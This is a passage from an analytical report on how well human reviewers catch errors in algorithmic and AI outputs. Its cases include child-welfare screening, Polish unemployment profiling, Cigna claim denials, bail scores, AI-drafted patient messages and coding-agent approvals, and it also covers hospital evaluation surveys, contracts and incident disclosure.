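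The evidence is weaker for errors in the other direction. Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 57% of these, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests that workers resisted some of the wrong flags. However, when the re-analysis compared the 41 with similar unflagged reports, workers seemed more likely to investigate the flagged ones, and those investigations less often led to services. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, but with so few cases it could be chance.

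### Why these workers could compensate, and what nobody learned

The call workers had heard the call themselves, and they could open the county's databases, where the information that the tool misread was still correct. They also had time, since a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report to the supervisor.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that experience also mattered, because many workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), using records from 76 workers. Less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior ones, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for the fault. Access to the right information is therefore a better explanation than experience, although the study did not measure whether the decisions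 were good.

The tool displayed only a number. If it had also displayed its inputs, a worker might have noticed that it counted no earlier reports for a family that had several, which might have exposed the fault. But workers might equally have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the databases.

The workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. Their good decisions protected particular children, but nobody learned from them that the tool needed repair. Even a supervisor who had studied the overrides could easily have concluded that staff were ignoring a good tool, because about 30% of reports with the lowest scores still led to an investigation.

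Records of decisions leave out the reasons for them, but transcripts of discussions can show some of those reasons. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match it. This habit would protect families when the score was faulty, but it would also lose the benefit of a correct score.

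### Near-automatic approval in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third of them ended up in the third profile, where most could expect no help. The system calculated the profile from 24 items, and a counsellor could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

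Changing a profile took effort and carried some risk for the counsellor, who had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision.

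The 0.58% figure understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, because they also decided what to enter. The list of reasons for not finding work had 22 options, and homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor entered "too much competition" if a client's main problem was having no address, and a lack of "self-presentation" skills if it was hygiene. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. These judgements could also make the outcome worse, and the software recorded none of them as overrides.

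Oddly, the official guidance allowed counsellors to override a client's profile when they sensed a discrepancy between the client's attitude and answers. Counsellors may therefore have made some of the few changes to correct the answers of clients they distrusted.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to get the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data it used. The government then planned to abolish it by December 2019. The pressure to do so came from campaigners, auditors and judges, and the override records had contained no obvious warning.

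### Doctors who signed denials in batches

US health insurers also use computers to select claims to deny. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews. Its PxDx system checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and marks the claim for denial if it is not. This needs no machine learning, but the doctor is in the same position as any reviewer who approves a computer's output.

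According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At a minute each, they would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files. Cigna called this description "incorrect" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they deny payment, not care.

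One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record, which showed that the test had found a deficiency, and decided the test had been necessary.

Patients have sued Cigna, and a federal judge in Sacramento let part of one class action proceed in view of the company's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is necessary, Courthouse News reported. A joint filing in that case, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), shows that the parties were still exchanging evidence in August 2026 and that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. Those pages may eventually show how often the denials were wrong, which can't be determined from the speed or number of signatures.

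| | Allegheny County | Polish job centres | Cigna's PxDx reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 25 to 35 minutes | About 5 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| What the reviewer had | The call and the family's records | A short interview and registration data | According to former staff, no patient file |
| Departures from the output | About a third of flagged reports | 0.58% of profiles | No published figure |

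The three cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. But a reviewer who has neither the file nor the time to read it can catch an error only by luck.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Many US courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Judges have the time and authority that Polish counsellors lacked, and they often depart from the recommendation, but it is harder to tell whether their decisions improve on it.

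When a judge detains someone against the algorithm's advice, no one can learn how that person would have behaved if released. Researchers can partly solve this problem in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants with a certain score, and 6 of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have released, the extra 30 defendants account for 9 of the missed appearances. That 30% rate is an estimate of how often some of the people the strict judge detained would have missed court.

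Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this kind of comparison to study bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average across all the judges would have hidden. The judges in this 10% seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others tended to overreact to striking events.

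In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see an algorithm's risk score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge.

Overrides can also be unfair. Cheng and Chouldechova describe Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky. For defendants with a moderate score, the recommended default was release without a money bond, and judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Allegheny County, however, workers' discretion narrowed the racial gap. They investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine points. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that following the tool alone would have led to investigations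 of 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

Judges in Maryland faced a problem similar to the Allegheny fault when people made arithmetic errors in calculating recommended sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, report that the judges discounted recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but, for violent offences, tended to follow ones that were mistakenly lenient. The Allegheny workers resisted scores that were too low and may have followed flags that were too severe. It would have been hard to predict which errors the reviewers in either place would correct and which they would follow.

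### Dictated notes and AI-drafted messages

*For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, the best result for human review in medicine. The figures appear to come from a 2018 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Li Zhou and colleagues, who followed 217 dictated notes at two US health care organisations. Speech-recognition software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the clinician who had dictated it then checked and signed it.

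The transcriptionists corrected most of the software's errors, reducing them from 7.4 to 0.4 per 100 words. The clinicians' own check reduced them to 0.3. A transcriptionist's job is to compare a text with a recording. The doctor at the clinic has patients waiting, no recording, and a draft that nobody has corrected, so it would be wrong to expect the same improvement from her approval.

The errors have also changed. Older speech-recognition software often produced words that made no sense in context, while newer systems write a fluent summary of the whole conversation. *For the record* reports invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in such summaries and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences.

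Records of AI-drafted replies to patients mostly show how often clinicians use the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several trials in working clinics. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and Garcia and colleagues found a mean rate of use of 20% across 162 clinicians. In a study by Afshar and colleagues, the rate was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later period, when nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians in that study sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

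If not using a draft counts as an override, the override rate in these clinics was between 64% and 88%, more than a hundred times the Polish rate. Some of these clinicians may have found it quicker to write their own reply, disliked the tone, or never looked at the draft, so the higher rate does not mean they were a hundred times better at catching errors. When Afshar and colleagues improved the instructions to the model, clinicians gave fewer drafts a "thumbs down" but did not use more of them.

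Tai-Seale and colleagues give examples in which physicians kept a draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. Physicians also spent more time reading messages when they had drafts, and no less time replying. Both findings suggest that the physicians were reading the drafts critically, but the study mainly measured time and length, which don't show how many errors reached patients.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

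AI agents that write software generate far more of these records. Such an agent can ask the user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The user can also turn off these requests and interrupt only when something looks wrong.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Anthropic also reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, in a separate 2026 post about a mode in which a second model checks the agent's actions.

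The 93% approval rate does not show whether the requests users refused were the dangerous ones. It also leaves out users who have switched the requests off. If the least careful users do this first, the approval rate among the rest will fall even though nobody has become more careful.

Interruptions are just as ambiguous. People stop an agent because it has made a mistake, but also because it is slow or they have changed their minds. Experienced users may interrupt more because they recognise trouble sooner, or because they give the agent harder tasks. Developers can see every approval and interruption in their logs, but they usually cannot see whether the finished program failed a month later at the company that runs it.

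### Why an override rate is not a catch rate

Like the 585 overrides of the two doctors in the earlier example, all these records mix caught errors with false alarms. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The records give only the override rate, which depends on three unknowns. A high rate may come from a bad system, a careful reviewer or a suspicious one.

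A very low override rate is more informative, because it limits how many errors the reviewers can have caught. Even if every override corrected an error, the catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, *e*. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, the counsellors corrected at most 12% of those by changing the profile (0.58/5). If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have corrected them all. The auditors' findings make the higher error rate more plausible, but nobody has measured it.

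A second problem is that the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Allegheny County learns whether a family needs services only if a worker investigates, so it may never discover that a worker was wrong to close a report. If a judge detains a defendant, the court can't learn whether he would have appeared.

Appeals against insurers are also an unreliable guide to how many denials are wrong, because the few people who appeal may have the strongest cases. After the Cigna investigation, ProPublica reported, the chair of a US House committee cited appeals in the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans. Members appealed about one in five denials of requests to cover a procedure, and about 80% of those denials were overturned. The chair suggested that PxDx denials might be wrong at similar rates. But the Medicare Advantage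 figures cover decisions made before treatment, and Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials.

Appeals data for all Medicare Advantage insurers leave wide uncertainty about how many denials were wrong. In 2024 people appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or 9.3% of all denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Assuming appeals always give the right answer, between 9.3% and 97.8% of denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

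Reversal rates also differ between programmes. In 2025 they were 67% in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. This could mean that Medicare Advantage insurers make more mistakes, or only that different people appeal in each programme.

### Ways to find out which outputs were wrong

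Once someone finds a fault, it can serve as a test of human review. If the software firm discovers that its drafting tool ignored old diagnoses for three months, it can run the same messages through the repaired tool and see which drafts change. The clinic can then check what its doctors did with the faulty drafts. This tests only the kind of error the fault produced, and, as in Allegheny, the affected cases may be unusual in other ways.

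It also requires good records. Neither Allegheny County nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so the study depended on the county having stored the scores that workers saw. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a fault that lasts two and a half years. The clinic's logs would also need to include the displayed output to be of much use.

The clinic could use random assignment even when nothing has broken. It could distribute messages among its doctors at random, so that differences in their patients' later hospital admissions would reflect the doctors more than the patients. It could also withhold the draft for a random share of messages to see what doctors write without one. Neither method identifies individual errors, and serious harm is rare enough that a single clinic might wait years for a clear result.

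Re-review is the most direct method. An independent reviewer with the full record judges a random sample of past outputs, including ones the first reviewer approved, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Unlike an appeals process, re-review doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Researchers used it to find that a Los Angeles court had granted all six defective default-judgment requests in their sample.

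Measuring a catch rate this way takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 3% of the clinic's drafts are wrong, an auditor has to re-read 1,000 drafts to find about 30 errors. If the doctor had caught 10 of those, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 51%. The software firm could narrow that range by combining audits from many clinics, if the clinics keep the original drafts and agree to share them.

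## What organisations report doing and what their contracts require

Surveys and interviews can reveal reasons that records of decisions leave out, because people can say how they check an AI system, which shortcuts they take and who they think should do the checking. But respondents are describing their own conduct and may make it sound more careful than it was.

### How developers oversee coding agents

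Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used AI agents at work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. They described four kinds of oversight work:

- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- They agreed a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces that they could test separately.
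- They watched the agent work and stepped in if it went wrong.
- They reviewed the finished code.

They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Their tasks were small and finished quickly, so a glance seemed enough. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This may explain how the experienced users in Anthropic's data interrupt their agents more often without watching them closely.

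The doctor at the clinic can do only the last of the four. She receives a finished draft, and she can't change the tool's instructions or agree a plan with it. One of the developers was in a similar position, because another team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model.

Reviewing finished code was the work that participants discussed most, and they had four shortcuts for it. Earlier experiments suggest where each could fail.

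| Shortcut | How an error could get through |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | Nobody thought to test for this error |
| Skim the summaries and the main parts of the code | The error looks ordinary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer cannot recognise the error |

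The second shortcut let through the silent defects in the earlier coding experiment. The fourth leaves the reviewer without what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much there is to read. An agent asked to fix one mistake may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. Some participants did review carefully when the stakes were high. One approved every line in a system that other people's work depended on. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

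The developers also used past failures to write better limits and instructions for their own projects, which is error feedback within a single team. The four kinds of work do not include reporting mistakes to the agent's supplier, but the interviews focused on how people worked with their agents and may not have prompted anyone to mention it.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, so their questions partly shaped the fourfold division. The participants were heavy users at well-resourced firms, and the researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

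### What the 74% figure counts

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents in 26 fields, including finance and health care. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or on trial with users. According to the abstract, 74% of production agents "depend primarily on human evaluation".

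The figure comes from a question that only 31 people answered, and they could choose more than one method.

| How respondents evaluate outputs | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| People check them | 74% | 23 |
| Another AI model judges them | 52% | 16 |
| Fixed rules check them | 42% | 13 |

About three quarters of the 31 respondents used human checking, and about 39% combined it with an AI judge. Their answers do not show whether human checking was their main method. Even in a random sample of this size, the true share using human checking could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through events about AI agents, an online course and professional networks.

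Human checking here can also mean that experts test a system during development or that someone approves its outputs in use. A software firm whose experts graded a few hundred drafts before launch could therefore choose the same answer as a clinic whose doctor reads every draft.

Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits how far an agent can go wrong before somebody has a chance to notice, but it doesn't show how often people notice. More than 90% of the systems serve people rather than other software, which Pan and colleagues say enables direct human oversight. This overstates the oversight, because 40% mainly serve external customers, who may be no better able than the kidney patient to recognise wrong advice.

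Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on methods such as user feedback and monitoring to find errors. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It gets feedback only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients, so similar errors could affect many cases before anyone notices a pattern.

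That team and one other used an AI judge to score the system's confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can show how often the judge was confidently wrong.

New models can also cause faults downstream. Teams had fitted their instructions and tests to a particular model's behaviour, and a newer model could break them. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement, which is possible only while the supplier still offers the old version.

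### Whether hospitals test models on their own patients

The EU AI Act calls for deployers to monitor their systems, and some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from US hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals each year about information technology. Since 2023 it has asked about predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A hospital can evaluate such a model locally, meaning on its own patients' data, to check for the loss of accuracy that may occur when a model is used on a new population.

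Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to do both.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared that survey with the next one and found an improvement.

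| Evaluated locally, for most or all models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 45% | 57% |
| Performance after deployment | No figure | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives somewhat lower figures for 2024, such as 66% for accuracy, probably because it counted a different set of hospitals. It also reports that about 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks for most or all of their models. Another 33% did none of the checks for that many models, though some of them may have checked a few.

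Everson and colleagues found, using the American Hospital Association's own survey, that only 53% of hospitals with predictive models monitored most or all of them after deployment. This does not support the association's February 2026 statement to the US health department that hospitals "continually assess" all the AI models they use (AHA, 2026).

In the same letter, AHA gives two reasons why monitoring is hard. Many AI systems are opaque, which makes their flaws difficult for a hospital to find, and inadequate payment has left many hospitals unable to invest in AI infrastructure. AHA wants developers to keep testing their products after release and suggests that regulators could require manufacturers to do more monitoring of riskier tools. AHA represents hospitals, so it has an interest in others doing more of the work. But the survey shows that hospitals with more money evaluate more,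 so the complaint about resources is plausible.

The share of hospitals that were unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to almost 17% in 2024, according to Huang and colleagues. This large increase might partly reflect a change in how hospitals answered the question. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who built a model will struggle to report an error to the right company.

### Generative AI spread faster than the evidence on checking it

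The survey's questions about accuracy and bias concerned predictive models. A tool that drafts replies is harder to evaluate. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the hospital can later check whether the patient did. A drafted reply has no such outcome to check, so an expert has to compare it with the patient's record.

Hospitals adopted generative AI quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and found that 77% used generative AI. They compare this with 32% a year earlier, but that figure covered only AI built into the electronic health record. The 2025 figure for built-in AI was 61%, so its use roughly doubled.

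By 2025, 42% of US hospitals used AI to write patient portal messages, as the clinic does. Of those, 77% got the tool only from their electronic health records supplier, so about a third of all US hospitals depend on that supplier alone for this function (0.42 × 0.77 ≈ 32%). This makes it easier for a hospital to know where to report errors, but a dissatisfied hospital has little leverage because changing its records system is a major project.

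Some hospitals adopted generative AI without an established practice of checking models. Everson and colleagues' figures imply that, among hospitals that already used both predictive and generative AI in 2024, about 23% did none of the three local checks for most of their predictive models. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals (small rural facilities) were less likely than others to use predictive AI in 2025, but they found no significant difference for generative AI. Generative AI is therefore reaching hospitals that may have few staff to evaluate it.

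Richwine and colleagues report who uses AI and where it comes from, but not who evaluates it. The questionnaire that AHA (2025) sent out that year also asked hospitals for what share of their AI tools they had information on development, testing and intended use, and for what share end users could see that information. The article does not include the answers, which would show how often a doctor could find out what a tool's supplier had tested.

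Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, usually through the person in charge of information technology. A hospital can say it evaluated a model whether it ran a careful study or looked at a few dozen cases. In a separate survey of 25 health-system executives, 92% said their organisations evaluated other companies' AI tools before deployment. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that the methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots.

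About half of hospitals did not answer the AHA survey (the response rate was 51.5% in 2024 and 55% in 2025). Those that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. The researchers gave extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, hospitals that are proud of their evaluation work may be more likely to respond. If hospitals with predictive models responded at the overall rate, and nothing were known about those that did not respond, the share doing all three checks could be anywhere from 24% to 73%. The extremes are unlikely, but the missing responses make the 47% estimate less certain.

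### Why people in a chain see harm as someone else's responsibility

Besides time and money, another obstacle is that people may not see an error as their responsibility. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study of AI supply chains. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of the study, building systems from separate components can divide responsibility so much that people answer only for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

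In the clinic's chain, an engineer at the model company might be responsible for how well the model handles medical questions in general, and an engineer at the software firm for whether the tool retrieves records without crashing. Both could care about their work and do it well, and the tool could still recommend ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease, because the error arises from how the model and the software work together.

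*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found a similar attitude in earlier interviews. Developers wanted to prevent harm but ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and usually treated responsibility as a financial, customer-relations or legal matter. When asked about responsibility for harm the system might cause, one developer mentioned adhering to contracts. Another, who worked on health care AI, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Developers may therefore feel more responsible when they are closer to the people affected, although one developer is weak evidence for that.

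More recent work describes the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is. Hopkins and colleagues attribute a "nobody's fault" environment partly to poor record-keeping. They also note that a problem that started with somebody else can damage a company's reputation. This should give the software firm a reason to care about the model's errors even if its engineers don't feel responsible for them.

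*No One to Blame* (2026) lists 20 themes to explain why nobody answers for AI failures, including gaps between organisations. It also describes how responsibility is diluted within a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share it. The clinic could therefore lose an error report between the doctor, the IT desk and the manager who bought the tool, before it reached the software firm.

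### What a contract can assign

A contract can oblige a party to deal with an error even if they do not feel responsible for it, but several common types of clause mainly determine who pays. A warranty is a promise that a product will meet a stated standard, a liability cap limits what the supplier owes, and an indemnity makes one party cover another's losses. These clauses affect how much each side can lose from errors but do not, by themselves, oblige anyone to report them.

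A clause that requires the customer to verify outputs does more, because it assigns the first of the six steps of error feedback. It gives that step to the clinic and leaves the other five open. If the clinic and the software firm wanted their contract to cover all six, they would need terms such as these:

| Step | What the contract could say |
|---|---|
| Notice | The clinic gives reviewers a minimum time per draft, and the firm displays the diagnoses they need |
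| Record | The tool saves each draft, the data behind it and the doctor's changes for an agreed number of years |
| Report | The clinic reports every dangerous draft, including those a doctor caught, and may lawfully send the patient's message |
| Trace | The firm investigates by a deadline, with access to the clinic's settings and the model company's logs |
| Correct | The firm repairs the fault by a deadline, or lets the clinic switch the function off without a penalty |
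| Deliver | The firm warns all its customers and identifies the earlier drafts that the fault may have affected |

The fourth row is hard to achieve through this contract alone, because the software firm can promise access to the model company's logs only if its own agreement with that company provides for it. The AI Act leaves the content of that agreement largely to the two companies. The last row also depends on the model company, which would have to tell the firm about model changes before the firm could warn its customers.

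Terms that protect patients can make some of these steps harder. The team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval had a contract that barred the model's supplier from training on its data, which included medical records. This is sensible, and Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. But depending on the wording, the software firm might need separate permission to show the model company the exchange that produced the ibuprofen draft. The contract could allow this for investigating faults while still forbidding training. Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worried about what happened to the data they sent to outside companies, and such worries may make people hesitate to attach evidence to a report.

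Contract terms can also deliberately restrict the flow of information. The 2025 AHA questionnaire asked hospitals whether electronic records suppliers had used contract or warranty terms to discourage connections with other companies' products, or had changed important terms on exchanging health information after installation. These questions concern patient records, not error reports, but a clinic that could not connect an independent drug checker to its records would lose one way of noticing bad drafts.

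A supplier's published terms may differ from what its customers have agreed. A large hospital group may negotiate a longer notice period or access to logs, as British banks obtained special terms for outsourcing, while a small clinic will often have to accept the standard terms. The clinics least able to monitor a tool may therefore also have the weakest rights to information about it. Better terms alone would not be enough, because a clinic with nobody to read logs would gain little from a right to inspect them.

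## Who notices failures and who is told

A law or contract can state who should report an error, while records of actual failures show who did, how long it took and whether other users heard about it. These records come from the press, regulators, company filings and companies' own accounts, and each source leaves out different failures.

### What companies tell investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compiles 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Two databases whose editors select cases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, supplied 2,872 of them. The other 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news reports by event, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. AI models labelled each incident's harm, provider and deployer. On a sample of 100 incidents,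 the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

The researchers then looked for these incidents in listed companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

| Stage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Recorded in the three databases | 9,001 |
| Involved a company that files with the SEC | 2,230 |
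| Company had filings both before and after the incident | 1,901 |
| Company's next filing named that kind of harm, or a filing reported the incident | 944 |
| Company mentioned the incident itself | 33 |

The companies therefore reported 1.7% of the 1,901 incidents, but this counts only SEC filings. A company that warned its customers, told a regulator or published an explanation on its website would still count as not having reported the incident. If the clinic's software firm were publicly listed and its ibuprofen draft put a patient in hospital, the firm might alert every clinic the same day but never tell investors, since one injury seldom affects a large company's value. So filings are a poor place to learn about particular failures, but the 1.7% figure does not show that companies hid the rest.

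Filings more often warn about a type of risk, sometimes in very general terms. Microsoft wrote in one filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and Allmendinger and colleagues count this as a warning about a chatbot that made things up. They checked 94 incidents that companies had apparently warned about. The matched passage described the right kind of harm in 89 of them, but almost half of those passages were general statements about the company's AI.

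Companies had warned of the relevant risk in their filings before 58% of incidents where they only provided the system and 24% of those where they only deployed it. Deployers may think their general warnings about defective products already cover AI. Companies had also disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, although the researchers studied the filings and did not measure the costs.

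Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used a stricter test and got a similar result. Of the 307 incidents they followed for 12 months each, companies specifically disclosed four and disclosed a legal consequence of three more. These seven tended to involve formal legal action or large losses, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. More severe incidents were not detectably more likely to be disclosed, but seven cases are too few to rule out a link. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so the second is only a partly independent check on the first.

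### How press coverage shapes the sample

A failure usually enters these databases because a journalist wrote about it. Large companies that operate in English get more coverage, and five of them (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 matched incidents. They may well have caused many failures, but they also have many users and many reporters watching them. A wrong draft at a small clinic would probably enter the databases only if someone sued or died.

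Matching incidents to SEC filings distorts the sample further. It excludes OpenAI, which is a private company, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Misuse, such as fraud with faked videos, makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often name no organisation that provided or deployed the system. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 398 of their original 1,389 incidents because the records named only individuals or generic actors, and another 400 because they could not confidently identify the organisation.

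Few reported incidents can be linked to upstream providers. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted suppliers of components, such as the model inside another company's product, they could match only 53 more incidents. The more likely reason seems to be that news reports name only the product people used, though it may also be that components are rarely at fault. A journalist writing about the ibuprofen draft would name the clinic and perhaps the software firm, but might have no way to find out which model was involved.

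The databases give a rough idea of how long failures take to become public. Where both dates are known, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date a database lists for the incident is 117 days, and for a quarter of these incidents it is longer than 485 days. The provider may have known much earlier. The figures exclude failures that never became public, so they don't measure how long a typical failure stays hidden.

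### Device reports and who files them

Medical devices should have better records because the US requires manufacturers and hospitals to report failures. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that health professionals, patients and carers may also report, but are not required to.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. One identifies microbes in patients' samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn that this does not show the two products are unusually dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

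*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, gives an example of such diligence. The Swedish maker of a radiotherapy planning program reported small issues more than 90 times and resolved them without a recall. Most categories of AI device had only one report in their entire time on the market. Ranking products' safety by number of reports would put the Swedish program near the bottom, far below a product whose maker never looked for faults.

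Only 5.2% of AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The share was higher for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may have fewer reports because they are safer, but many are also newer, and their errors, such as a wrong number on a screen, are easier to overlook than a broken implant.

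Even finding the reports is difficult. Ong and colleagues examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not mark which devices contain AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but the researchers doubted that all of them belonged on it. They had to start from products they already knew, look up their category codes and screen everything with similar codes by hand. A hospital that wanted to know whether others had trouble with a tool would face the same search.

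### Whether a report reveals the AI's part

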